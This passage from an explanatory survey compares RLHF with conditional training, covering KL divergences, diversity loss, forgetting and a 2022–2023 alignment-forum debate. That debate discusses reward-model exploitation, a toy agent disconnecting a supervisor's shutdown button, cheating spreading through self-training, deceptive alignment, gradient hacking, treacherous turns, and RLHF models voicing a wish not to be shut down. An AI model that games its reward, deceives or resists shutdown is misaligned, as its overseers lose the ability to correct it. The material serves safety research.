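| Average chance of a "good" rating | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

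With β at 0.5, the policy is the base model conditioned on approval from two independent raters. With β at 0.1, it is conditioned on approval from ten. Lowering β gradually turns conditioning into reward maximization. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe the penalty as setting the size of the update. A weak penalty amounts to taking the evidence as "absolute truth", while a strong one allows only a modest change. Real raters make some of the same mistakes, so ten approvals from them are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, but a small β updates the policy as if they were independent.

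The same proof also appears in the appendix to a post by Sam Marks on the safety of such methods and in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), where the reward is the log-probability of favourable feedback.

### Rewards that are not log-probabilities

When the earlier example used the chance of a good rating as the reward, rather than its logarithm, the penalized policy only resembled the conditioned one, and no value of β would have made them equal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's proof requires rewards of zero or less, because a positive reward would make exp(r) greater than 1, which can't be a probability.

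Adding the same number to every reward leaves π\* unchanged, so a developer can shift any reward with a maximum until its top value is zero. One can then sample from π\* by drawing answers from π₀ and keeping each with probability exp(r(y)/β). In that sense, the optimum of RLHF is always the base model conditioned on passing this filter. But nobody applied the filter to any text, and passing it may not correspond to any judgement a person would make. Conditioning in this sense also need not be cautious, since at β = 0.1 one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000.

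For a reward model trained on comparisons, the event is roughly that an answer y beats a reference answer much better than anything the base model usually writes. The chance of this is nearly proportional to exp(r(y)), so at β = 1 the best policy is roughly the base model conditioned on winning the comparison.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, often use a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with such rewards a small β has the opposite effect to the one in the table. Suppose a checker accepts only the third and fourth answers, which have base probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. The best policy is correct 40% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.2, and the third answer stays three times as likely as the fourth. As β approaches zero, their probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25, which is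 exactly the base model conditioned on being correct. At β = 0, every distribution over correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective does not favor the conditioned distribution over a policy that repeats a single correct answer.

### Forward and reverse KL

The discussion so far concerns the optimum. The two methods approach it from different directions, so a model that falls short of it will differ depending on which method trained it.

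Conditional training lowers the forward KL, D(π\* ‖ π), by lowering the cross-entropy on text labelled "good". RLHF with a KL penalty lowers the reverse KL, D(π ‖ π\*). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that forward KL penalizes the model wherever the target has probability and the model has too little, which encourages the model to cover everything in the target. Reverse KL penalizes the model only where it puts probability, so the model can produce one kind of good answer and ignore the rest.

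In a made-up example, the target distribution gives two good answers a probability of 49.5% each and a bad answer 1%. A broad model gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30%, while a narrow model gives them 98%, 1% and 1%.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad model, even though that model gives the bad answer 30% of the time. The narrow model has the lower reverse KL, even though it almost never gives one of the good answers. A model that could match the target exactly would score zero on both, so the choice between the two divergences would not matter.

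RL uses reverse KL because forward KL requires samples from the target distribution, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from it intractable. Conditional training gets such samples easily, because the text labelled "good" is already a sample from a conditioned distribution. However, the prior in that distribution is whatever produced the text. If people wrote the labelled examples, the model learns the distribution of people's well-rated writing rather than the base model's distribution conditioned on "good". The two methods share a target only if the labelled text comes from the base model or something very like it.

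### What training reaches, and the loss of diversity

Dymetman tested how far a trained policy can end up from the target in a setting small enough to compute exactly. The setting has three tokens and 27 possible sequences of length three. A sequence is valid if its last token equals its first, and the base model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The policy is limited to choosing each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the third.

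At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. Entropy fell from about 3.1 in the base model to 0.04 at the smallest β, whereas perfect conditioning would have lowered it only to 2.0. So some of the lost diversity came from dropping wrong answers, but most of it came from failing to reach the target.

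Using forward KL would not have fixed this model. The policy that minimized it kept far more of the valid sequences, but produced a valid one only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model. Large language models are much more flexible than Dymetman's policy, and he predicts qualitatively that they will collapse too but does not prove it. He also found collapse at small β when the policy could represent the conditioned distribution exactly, so limited capacity is not the only cause.

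Diversity does fall in practice. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several studies in which RLHF substantially reduced the variety of a model's outputs despite the KL term. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RL narrowed the range of answers even to questions the model had not yet solved, where it had no correct answers to concentrate on. The KL penalty protects diversity only weakly, since it is also a reverse KL. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising β reduced the reverse KL between the policy and the reference model quickly but the forward KL much more slowly, which indicates that the policy was still dropping kinds of answer that the reference model would give.

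In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), including Dymetman, trained a model towards an explicit target, the base model conditioned on correctness. They used a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. On a theorem-proving benchmark in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, their method covered more problems than any earlier method they compared. This is good evidence that the direction of the divergence affects diversity.

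RL is not the only cause of lost diversity, though. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured a significant drop in diversity after ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy, which minimizes forward KL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a base model with versions trained only with RL and with fully trained models. Across 15 tasks, the RL-only versions kept between 88% and 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the fully trained models kept less. The fully trained models also gave much better answers, so developers may accept part of the loss.

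### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley inferred from their derivation that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They argued that without a KL term, even a perfect reward would make the model collapse onto a single text. They also pointed to generative distributional control, which minimizes forward KL and is not equivalent to RL, yet gets results comparable to RLHF.

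The first half of that argument is less convincing now. *DAPO* (2025) presents an open system that trains reasoning models without the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which removes one of the usual reasons for staying close. But DeepSeek-R1 was trained using GRPO with a KL penalty, and *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without the penalty, while a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A penalty that small hardly limits how far the best policy can move, so it probably helped by stabilizing training.

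Even in RLHF, the explicit KL penalty may have less effect than the derivation suggests. Hubinger and colleagues cite a finding that, at the same KL distance, training with a penalty yields a higher reward-model score than stopping training early, but no improvement in real quality. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, even without the penalty.

In theory, RL can amount to conditioning even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proved that with a 0/1 reward, an idealized form of policy training ends at the fully correct policy closest in KL to where it started. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is the base model conditioned on being correct. The proof treats training as repeatedly refitting the model almost completely to its own correct answers, and it assumes a mathematical property that neural networks generally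 lack. Small gradient steps behave differently. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely correct answer becomes even more likely relative to the other correct ones.

### Whether RL stays closer to the base model

The earlier finding that models forget less after RL than after supervised fine-tuning also comes from *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For RL they used a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. For supervised training in mathematics and chemistry they used correct answers written by stronger models. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task.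 They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

RL left the old scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the old scores. The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the base model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment, which the team could run to convergence hundreds of times, it explained 96%. Measures of how much the parameters had changed explained 34% to 58%.

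In the image experiment, the network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. The team could therefore compute, for each image, the correct labelling closest to the original network's guesses. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, and supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's results. So training on the model's own outputs, which the team had identified as the cause of RL's advantage, helps because those outputs stay near what the model already does. The reward and the loss do not explain the advantage.

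Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached much the same view at the same time with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their comparison bears more directly on conditioning, because one of their supervised methods trained only on the starting model's own correct answers, which are samples from that model conditioned on being correct. The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell shows the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL from the starting model.

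| Training method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, own correct answers | 6.9; KL 52.4 | 34.6; KL 39.3 | 25.3; KL 796.7 |
| Supervised, a larger model's answers | 26.2; KL 61.1 | 28.9; KL 48.4 | 24.2; KL 1,254.7 |
| RL (GRPO) | 1.6; KL 2.6 | 0.3; KL 4.1 | −0.6; KL 70.6 |

The first row shows that supervised training can end up far from its target distribution. A model that went from 50% to 90% correct purely by reweighting its own answers would have a KL of about 0.5 on this measure. Training for two passes over five samples per prompt produced a much larger KL. A lower learning rate reduced both forgetting and the gain on the new task. Generating new answers at the start of each pass let supervised training match or beat the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from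 RL made no difference in most cases; the exception was Llama models trained to follow instructions.

Chen, Razin and colleagues used a simulation to reconcile these results with the account in which forward KL preserves variety. When the model's distribution had a single peak, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. When it had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, reverse KL moved the second peak and left the first in place, while forward KL pulled probability away from the old peak to cover the new target. RL can therefore make a model's answers to one kind of question less varied while leaving its other skills intact. In the same simulation, though, RL also caused forgetting once the new target was far enough away.

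The link between distance from the base model and forgetting has held up less well than the finding that RL causes less forgetting. Across all their runs, Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, and in the table the supervised method with the lower KL forgot more in two of the three tasks. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two models that had drifted equally far by a different measure. One retained 83% of its earlier performance, and the other, which had learned from a teacher's corrections to its own outputs, retained 95%. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found an RL model that forgot less than a supervised one despite a larger KL from the base model. The comparison is uneven because their RL run continued from the supervised model, and they measured KL on the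 old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one.

Supervised training does not always do worse, however. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that its effect depends on how well the teacher's answers suit the student, and reports that one supervised model beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that none of them had trained on. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that supervised training can generalize as well as RL if the data are suitable and plentiful. None of these experiments labeled text by quality, so they are only indirect evidence about conditional training. They do suggest that offline conditional training lacks the feature that best explains why RL preserves so much of the base model, which is learning from text the model itself wrote.

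## 2022–2023: The safety argument for conditioning instead of optimizing reward, and the replies

RLHF and conditioning can have the same ideal end point, so the case for conditioning has to rest on how training behaves before reaching it and on what developers ask for in practice. Between July 2022 and February 2023, several alignment researchers made such arguments, mostly in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Most of the replies are in the comments.

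### The case for conditioning

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Sam Marks, 2022) proposed training a decision transformer on records of people doing a task, then conditioning it on a high score, instead of building an agent to optimize the score. Marks drew an analogy to generating images. Adjusting an image to maximize a cat classifier's score produces a jumble of whiskers and ears, while a model trained on captioned pictures and conditioned on the caption "cat" produces an ordinary cat. Marks feared that an agent optimizing the world for a score would produce something like the jumble, but was not very confident in the reasoning and wanted experiments to test it.

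Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, argued in December 2022 that conditioning was the better choice for the language models of the time, though not clearly for agents acting in the real world. According to Steiner, RLHF trains something like an agent that steers text towards outcomes it prefers, while conditioning trains a model to reproduce the range of answers people give at a certain rating. Two months later, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Bowman and Perez (2023) summarized their experiments and listed safety properties they expected conditional training to have. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues were more guarded in *Interactions with other approaches*, part of their study of predictors. They thought careful conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level work out of language models, but saw a particular danger in decision transformers.

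A commenter objected to Steiner's contrast between agents and predictors on the grounds that PPO, decision transformers and ordinary fine-tuning all produce a policy. Even pretraining, the commenter argued, can be described as imitating an expert whose actions are the text of the internet, so there was no reason why reinforcement learning in particular should create an agent. Steiner replied that a predictor's outputs are easier to interpret as probabilities, because its loss rewards accurate ones, but conceded that saying RLHF tries to get the highest possible score had been sloppy. Whether to call a policy an agent matters little here, and the arguments that follow are about which policies the two methods produce.

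### Exploiting the reward model

Conditional training does not push a model to maximize reward, so Korbak, Bowman and Perez expected it to exploit the reward model's mistakes less. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) made a version of this argument in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's 2022 post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. Human raters approve of impressive invented answers more readily than "I don't know". In text written by people, sounding well reasoned is at least correlated with being well reasoned, but reinforcement learning optimizes for sounding well reasoned and can break that correlation. Dalrymple argued that generating answers and keeping only the well-rated ones preserves it.

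Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, replied with a toy model of how this could happen. In it, a language model mixes three abilities. One produces text that is both true and persuasive, another adds only truth, and the third adds only persuasiveness. The abilities have weights that add up to 1, and raters can measure only persuasiveness.

As an invented example, suppose the three abilities are worth 1, 1 and 2 points on average, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights start out equal. An average output scores 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. About one output in sixty scores 2 or more for persuasiveness, and outputs at exactly 2 average 1.17 for truth, because the first ability, which also adds to truth, contributed to many of those scores. Reinforcement learning that can change only the weights would put all the weight on the third ability, so its outputs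 would also average 2 for persuasiveness, but 0 for truth.

Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, pointed out that no choice of weights lets this model produce the filtered distribution by itself. Filtering does better because it draws many samples and discards most of them. A conditionally trained model would have the same limit because it has to write the good answers directly. The example therefore supports filtering more than conditional training. Marks also doubted that the example captured much of the reward hacking seen in practice, which also occurs when developers pick the best of many samples.

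Shlegeris saw no general reason to expect worse exploitation from RLHF with a KL penalty, because its ideal result is just a reweighted base model. Erik Jenner, another researcher in the thread, accepted that changing a model's parameters can destroy a correlation that selection would preserve. But he suspected that filtering seems safer mainly because nobody filters hard enough to match the ratings of a fine-tuned model. Rohin Shah of DeepMind expected conditioning to do worse in one respect. Conditioning can reach a high score only through increasingly extreme outputs, where the score may stop tracking quality, whereas reinforcement learning can change how the model produces its answers.

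The only relevant measurement in the thread came from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who had compared reinforcement learning with picking the best of many samples. The reward model's score tracked a stand-in for true quality similarly under both methods. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, added that at equal scores the reinforcement learning policy had moved much further from the base model. That extra distance apparently did not make it worse on the quality measure. The comparison did not include conditional training. Steiner granted that conditioning also exploits the raters, more so as the requested score becomes more extreme.

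### Quantilization

Several of these researchers hoped to limit exploitation by asking for a good score instead of the best one. The idea goes back to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's 2015 announcement of the proposal, *New paper*, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, with nothing in its goal to stop it from causing a crash.

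A quantilizer starts from a base distribution π₀, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from that part in proportion to the original probabilities:

$$Q_q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. In a hypothetical example, a base model has 1,000 equally likely answers. For 999 of them, the score equals the true quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The last answer is worthless but scores 200 because it fools the scorer.

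| Answers kept | Chance of the worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 50 |
| Top 50% | 0.2% | 75 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 94 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 90 |
| Only the best | 100% | 0 |

Most of the possible improvement comes before the worthless answer becomes common. A developer could get the result in the third row by labelling the base model's top 10% of answers "good" and the rest "bad", training on all of them, and then asking for a "good" answer. This assumes the model learns the labelled distribution perfectly.

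As Chan explained in the same thread, Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal under a limit on expected harm. Suppose the designers don't know what harm an action might do, and require that a policy's expected harm be at most t times that of the base distribution, however harm is defined. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected score. Chan added that RLHF with a KL penalty is optimal for a related problem, in which the true reward is known to be close to the one used in training.

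The guarantee is relative to the base distribution. If one in a thousand of its answers would cause a disaster and scores in the top 10%, the top-10% quantilizer gives such an answer 1% of the time. The guarantee also weakens over many steps, because actions that are each fairly normal can add up to an abnormal plan, as a commenter on Marks's post observed. Quantilizing at 10% separately on each of five steps can make a five-step plan up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

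How close a conditioned model comes to a quantilizer depends on what the developer asks for. Marks described three options. Conditioning on a fixed target score gives something like a satisficer, a system that aims for "good enough". Conditioning on a percentile of past scores gives a quantilizer, which Marks preferred. The third option multiplies each action's probability by exp(reward), which is the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty at β = 1. Marks was more nervous about this one, because an action with a very high reward becomes likely even if it was rare in the data.

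Chan's example in the Shlegeris thread illustrates the difference. It has a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000, all equally likely at first. Conditioning on a reward above 99 produces the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 samples. For the best penalized policy to produce it as rarely, the penalty strength β would have to be about 22,000. The best ordinary sentence would then be only 0.5% more likely than the worst, so the policy would hardly have improved.

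Chan noted that the problem arises only if nobody clips the reward. With rewards clipped at 100 and β set to 1, the best penalized policy averages a reward of about 99 and produces the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 attempts. Conditioning did well in the original example because it ignored how far a score lay above the threshold, and a developer using RLHF can get the same protection by clipping the reward. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for much the same reason.

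### Asking for rewards that nobody has earned

Hubinger and colleagues liked that decision transformers let a developer request an exact level of reward, and so avoid asking for more ability than the task needs or the model has. But the same control makes it easy to request a reward far above any in the training data. For this reason, they judged decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning "in the hands of an uncareful user".

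The earlier objection to conditioning on very high scores was that the data don't determine what the model should output. If the model predicts text about the world, its output also depends on who would have written text that good. Hubinger and colleagues worry throughout their paper that a model might predict the output of other AI systems, possibly malicious ones, without the developers noticing. Conditioning on a very high score can make such an author more probable.

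Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a text comes from an AI system more capable than any person. One person in ten can reach a certain score, and one in a million can reach a higher one. Half of the AI system's texts would reach the lower score, and half would also reach the higher. Given the lower score, the chance that the AI system wrote the text is about 0.05%. Given the higher score, it is about 98%. The numbers are invented, but by Bayes' rule even a perfect predictor would show this effect whenever people almost never reach the requested score and an AI system often would.

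*A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* (2023), which announces software for training language models on numerical rewards, cites Marks and Steiner for the possible safety benefits but does not take this risk into account. It lists as an advantage that a user can request a reward of 2 when the highest in training was 1. Using only two labels, "good" and "bad", prevents that request, but a developer can still set the threshold for "good" so high that few human-written texts pass.

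### Staying near human text

Human text and records of human behaviour contain constraints that nobody put into the reward. In Marks's example, people doing a task never knock over vases, so a model trained on their behaviour is unlikely to do so either, even if breaking a vase would raise the score. Korbak, Bowman and Perez made the same argument about web text. The preferences expressed there are varied and inconsistent, but they give catastrophic outcomes very little probability, so a model prompted with something close to its training text should behave predictably.

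Raymond D's *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (2024) gives the example of a player trying to score points in a video game. In 1% of games, a supervisor presses a button that ends the game and sets the score to zero, but the player can disconnect the button. Standard reinforcement learning would learn to disconnect the button immediately. A decision transformer trained on players who rarely disconnected it would also rarely disconnect it, even when conditioned on success. If 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button, and this affected their scores only by preventing shutdown, then about 1.01% of the successful players disconnected it.

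Commenters found two ways to undo this. In the first, the supervisor may press the button at any step, and the user asks for a score that a player would almost never reach without disconnecting it. If leaving the button connected makes that score a hundred times less likely, about half of the players who reach it will have disconnected the button, and the model will disconnect it about as often. The second is to retrain the model repeatedly on its own successful games. Disconnecting then becomes slightly more common each round, and in the original game it would become the majority behaviour after about 460 rounds. Raymond D acknowledged that the example depends entirely on the training data.

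A predictor can also stray from what people write, because forward KL only lightly penalizes giving some probability to text no person would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought that mode collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow range of outputs, might even be good for safety. Korbak, Bowman and Perez had listed the absence of mode collapse as an advantage of conditional training. Steiner also valued varied outputs, mainly when a person wants to choose among several suggestions.

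Steiner's critic doubted that conditioning would preserve variety. The closest large-scale example at the time was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples without PPO. It showed so much mode collapse that people on the forum had mistakenly attributed the collapse to RLHF. Steiner had no ready explanation and suggested that this training might have been equivalent to a step of reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that fine-tuning on outputs selected for high reward is essentially the same as the reinforcement learning update. Text-davinci-002 is weak evidence about conditional training because it had no labelled bad examples to predict, but it shows that a prediction loss alone does not keep a model's outputs varied.

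In a forum discussion in early 2023, Christiano disputed the broader claim that predicting text has a safety property which RLHF removes. A commenter had argued that a base model is safe to the extent that it reflects the world as it is. Training it to be polite, the commenter said, makes it predict a world where conversations are more polite than they really are, which could change its other predictions unpredictably. Christiano replied that most of the differences attributed to RLHF already appeared with supervised fine-tuning. Christiano could not see what safety property was lost in moving from predicting internet text to predicting people who demonstrate good answers in a laboratory, and thought the idea was close to magical thinking.

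Christiano also compared the two methods on useful work. Users seldom need a plain continuation of web text. To get something better, they might condition on a future AI having written the text, or ask which action leads to a certain result. Christiano considered such requests much less safe than predicting demonstrations, and thought that if they did improve the results, they would likely bring back nearly all the difficulties of RLHF.

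Christiano did accept one difference. A model that imitates people won't deliberately do what those people would not do, whereas RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get a high rating. This is the same concern as reward model exploitation, and it also applies to conditional training when the requested rating is high enough.

The commenter also worried that RLHF makes models imitate more agent-like characters. An Anthropic study had found that RLHF models often expressed a wish not to be shut down. Marks replied that putting "good" in front of the best outputs and then prompting the model with "good" would favor the same characters, since the most useful outputs read as if a purposeful agent had written them. Another participant noted that the Anthropic study had found much the same behavior in large models without RLHF.

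### Learning only from fixed data

With conditional training on a fixed dataset, the model cannot influence the data it learns from. Korbak, Bowman and Perez counted this as protection against feedback loops, in which a model's outputs gradually change its own training data. They also counted it as protection against gradient hacking, a hypothetical case in which a model behaves in training so as to control how the training changes it. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on Shlegeris's post, argued that a very capable model gets no chance to manipulate raters during training if they score only text by people or weaker models. He expected this to need more feedback, because many of the ratings would be of text unlike anything the model would write.

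Marks saw that a model trained only on human records would not perform much better than the best people in them. Marks proposed improving it by training it on its own attempts, as with the online decision transformer. This removes the protection of fixed data, because the model can then learn from its own cheating, and in time cheating or deception could come to look normal and highly rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues warned that training a model on its own outputs also makes it more likely to predict an AI's output instead of a person's, and can lead to predictions that come true only because the model made them.

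Marks hoped that bad behaviour would at least spread slowly. In Marks's example from the comments, an agent remembers its last 10,000 episodes and conditions on scores in the top 5%. By chance, it finds a way to cheat that beats every earlier score. Only one of the 500 episodes in the top 5% contains cheating, so a model that predicts those episodes well should cheat about once in 500 attempts.

A commenter thought that a single enormous score might change a large model's behaviour at once. Such a model learns how its environment works, not just which actions usually go with which scores, so it might infer that far higher rewards are available and revise its idea of a top score. Marks answered that the program, not the model, calculates the target from the stored episodes, and that training teaches the model to behave as in past episodes with that score, not to look for ways to reach it.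 This describes the loss accurately, but the commenter was worried about how a large network would generalize from it, which neither had tested.

Even on Marks's assumptions, cheating spreads quickly within a few rounds. Suppose 10,000 new episodes replace the old ones each round, the model predicts perfectly, and cheating always beats honest play. The first new batch contains about 20 cheating episodes, which make up 4% of the next top 500. The second contains 400, or 80% of the top 500. By the third, every episode in the top 5% involves cheating. Each round multiplies the share of cheating by up to 20, so repeated mild selection eventually has the same effect as strong selection.

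Marks suggested always taking half of the data from the original human records. In this example, that would lower the factor from 20 to 10, which slows the spread without stopping it. The slow start gives people a chance to intervene. Reviewers of the first batch would have about 20 cheating episodes to find before the behaviour became common, and Marks wanted them to give those episodes low scores. This works only if they recognize the cheating.

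### A short-sighted objective

The last main argument concerns goals that a model might acquire in training. Korbak, Bowman and Perez described the loss in conditional training as simple and myopic, or short-sighted. They thought this might make long-term goals less likely, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues described a myopic predictor as one that makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never chooses an early output to make later text easier to predict. Such a predictor would have no reason to take over the world's computers to predict better.

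*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* uses the term "goal agnostic" for a system whose only preferences concern which output goes with which input. Such a system has no default incentive to act on the world. In the discussion with Christiano, a commenter argued that a predictor keeps this property when it is conditioned on a label, because the label is part of the input. If the predictor had a goal of its own, the goal would distort its predictions, and the training loss would correct the distortion. The predictor might still predict a deceptive character, but it would have no reason to hide how it made that prediction.

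Christiano was not persuaded. We know what training optimizes each model for, prediction accuracy in one case and reward in the other, but not what either model is itself trying to achieve. Both produce actions with predictable effects, and Christiano asked the commenter what "fighting" its developers would mean for one model and not the other. The commenter's answer relied on the training loss correcting every distortion. But the loss corrects only errors in the training data, and a deceptively aligned model would predict those data well. Marks likewise listed deceptive alignment among the problems that training agents by prediction mostly leaves unsolved.

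A loss that scores one prediction at a time can also produce far-sighted behaviour. A model trained to predict chess grandmasters' moves one by one has to reproduce the results of their planning. Labelling whole texts has this effect more directly, because a text labelled "good" has to begin with words that tend to lead to a good ending. Hubinger and colleagues made an exception for such cases in their account of myopia, because a predictor may do anything that the agent it is predicting would do.

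They also doubted that a model remains a predictor after further training. Supervised training on labelled data might preserve whatever made the base model safe, but only if the new data resemble the pretraining data closely enough. They left open whether a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor working under some condition, which they called the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the main advantage of conditional training is that developers know the condition, a point Korbak, Bowman and Perez made themselves. But a "good" label is as ambiguous as a reward based on the same ratings. A reward for beauty, for example, could teach a model to aim for beauty, for one rater's taste, or for whatever flatters the rater.

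### Safety at a given level of performance

Supporters of conditioning expected it to have drawbacks. Steiner thought it tends to perform worse because learning the distribution of answers at every rating is much harder than learning to give well-rated ones. Korbak, Bowman and Perez did not expect their method to use human feedback as efficiently as RLHF does in producing an assistant like ChatGPT. They proposed using it to reduce the amount of RLHF a model needs.

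This matters for safety because developers usually need a certain level of performance. Christiano compared the methods at equal usefulness and thought RLHF was probably no less safe than imitation or conditioning. He expected the difference to be small and thought experiments should settle the question. Shlegeris gave a reason to expect RLHF to be safer than prompting, which also applies to any other method that draws out less of a model's ability. Suppose a task requires a performance of 60 on some scale. A method that draws out 90% of a model's ability can do the task with a model rated 67, while one that draws out 60% needs a model rated 100. The stronger model is more capable of a treacherous turn, in which it cooperates until it can seize control.

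Shah restated the argument with separate terms for the ability developers want and the ability to carry out a treacherous turn. The conclusion follows if RLHF elicits more of the desired ability than the alternative does, and no more of the ability to carry out a treacherous turn. Nobody in the thread had evidence for the second condition, which supporters of conditioning reject.

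## 2023: Conditional training tested during pretraining

Most arguments for conditioning came without experiments. The main exception was the paper *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which Korbak, Bowman and Perez summarized in a forum post of the same title. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) credits Perez with the initial idea. Korbak turned the idea into experiments and ran most of them, and six other people contributed.

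Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate all of its data, including insults, private addresses and untidy code. Developers usually tried to remove these behaviors by fine-tuning the model after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues wanted the model to learn the difference between desirable and undesirable text from the start of training. They kept the undesirable text in the data because removing it can make a model less capable and less robust.

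### A label for every sentence

The method starts with an automatic scorer that gives a reward to each segment of a document. A segment is one sentence of prose or one line of code. If the reward reaches a threshold, a program puts a "good" control token in front of the segment, and otherwise it puts a "bad" one there. The model then trains on the marked-up text with the ordinary next-token loss:

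$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \ldots, c_n, x_n)$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the segments of a document and c₁ to cₙ are their control tokens. The loss also covers the control tokens, so the model learns to predict whether the next segment will be good.

CTRL, a 2019 model, was trained with one control code on each training sequence. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked substantially better. They don't say why, but a label on a whole page wouldn't show which part of the page was offensive. The sentiment labels in the 2017 film-review experiments had the same problem.

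To generate prose, the team started the model with a single "good" token and then set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so only the first sentence had a label and the model had to keep following it through the rest of the text. For code, they blocked only the "bad" token, so the model could write "good" before each new line. A program deleted these tokens afterwards.

They also left a random 1% of segments unlabelled during training. This made the model slightly better at predicting text written by GPT-3, which contains no control tokens, and barely affected how often it produced unwanted text.

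For toxicity, the threshold was a 0.00056 probability that the sentence was toxic. In the comments on the forum post, Korbak described the thresholds as cautious, with only about the safest 5% of sentences labelled "good" and the other 95% labelled "bad". For personal information and Python style, the threshold was zero, so a segment was good only if the scorer detected no problems in it.

With a 5% cut-off, the target is close to the quantilizer described earlier. The model should imitate ordinary web sentences from the least toxic 5%, and over the data as a whole, no sentence should become more than 20 times as common as before. This limit applies to the ideal result of training, and a real model can exceed it.

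### The rival methods

The team compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. One was filtering, which means discarding documents whose average reward is too low and training normally on the rest. Korbak said in the comments that they kept the best 25% of documents. Since every model trained on the same number of tokens, the filtered model went through its data about four times.

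Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good segments but pushes down the probability of the tokens in bad ones. For a token x in a bad segment, the loss is

$$-\alpha \log\big(1 - P_\theta(x \mid \text{earlier text})\big)$$

which grows as the model gives that token more probability. The number α sets how strongly bad text counts. A model trained this way is no longer a predictor in the sense used here, because it learns to give some text less probability than the data would justify.

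Reward-weighted regression multiplies the ordinary loss on each segment by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the result would be the distribution of the web text multiplied by exp(R/β). The best policy in RLHF with a KL penalty has the same form, with the reference model in place of the web text. In the toxicity experiment, rewards ranged from −1 to 0 and the team settled on a β of 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still counted 0.37 times as much as a harmless one.

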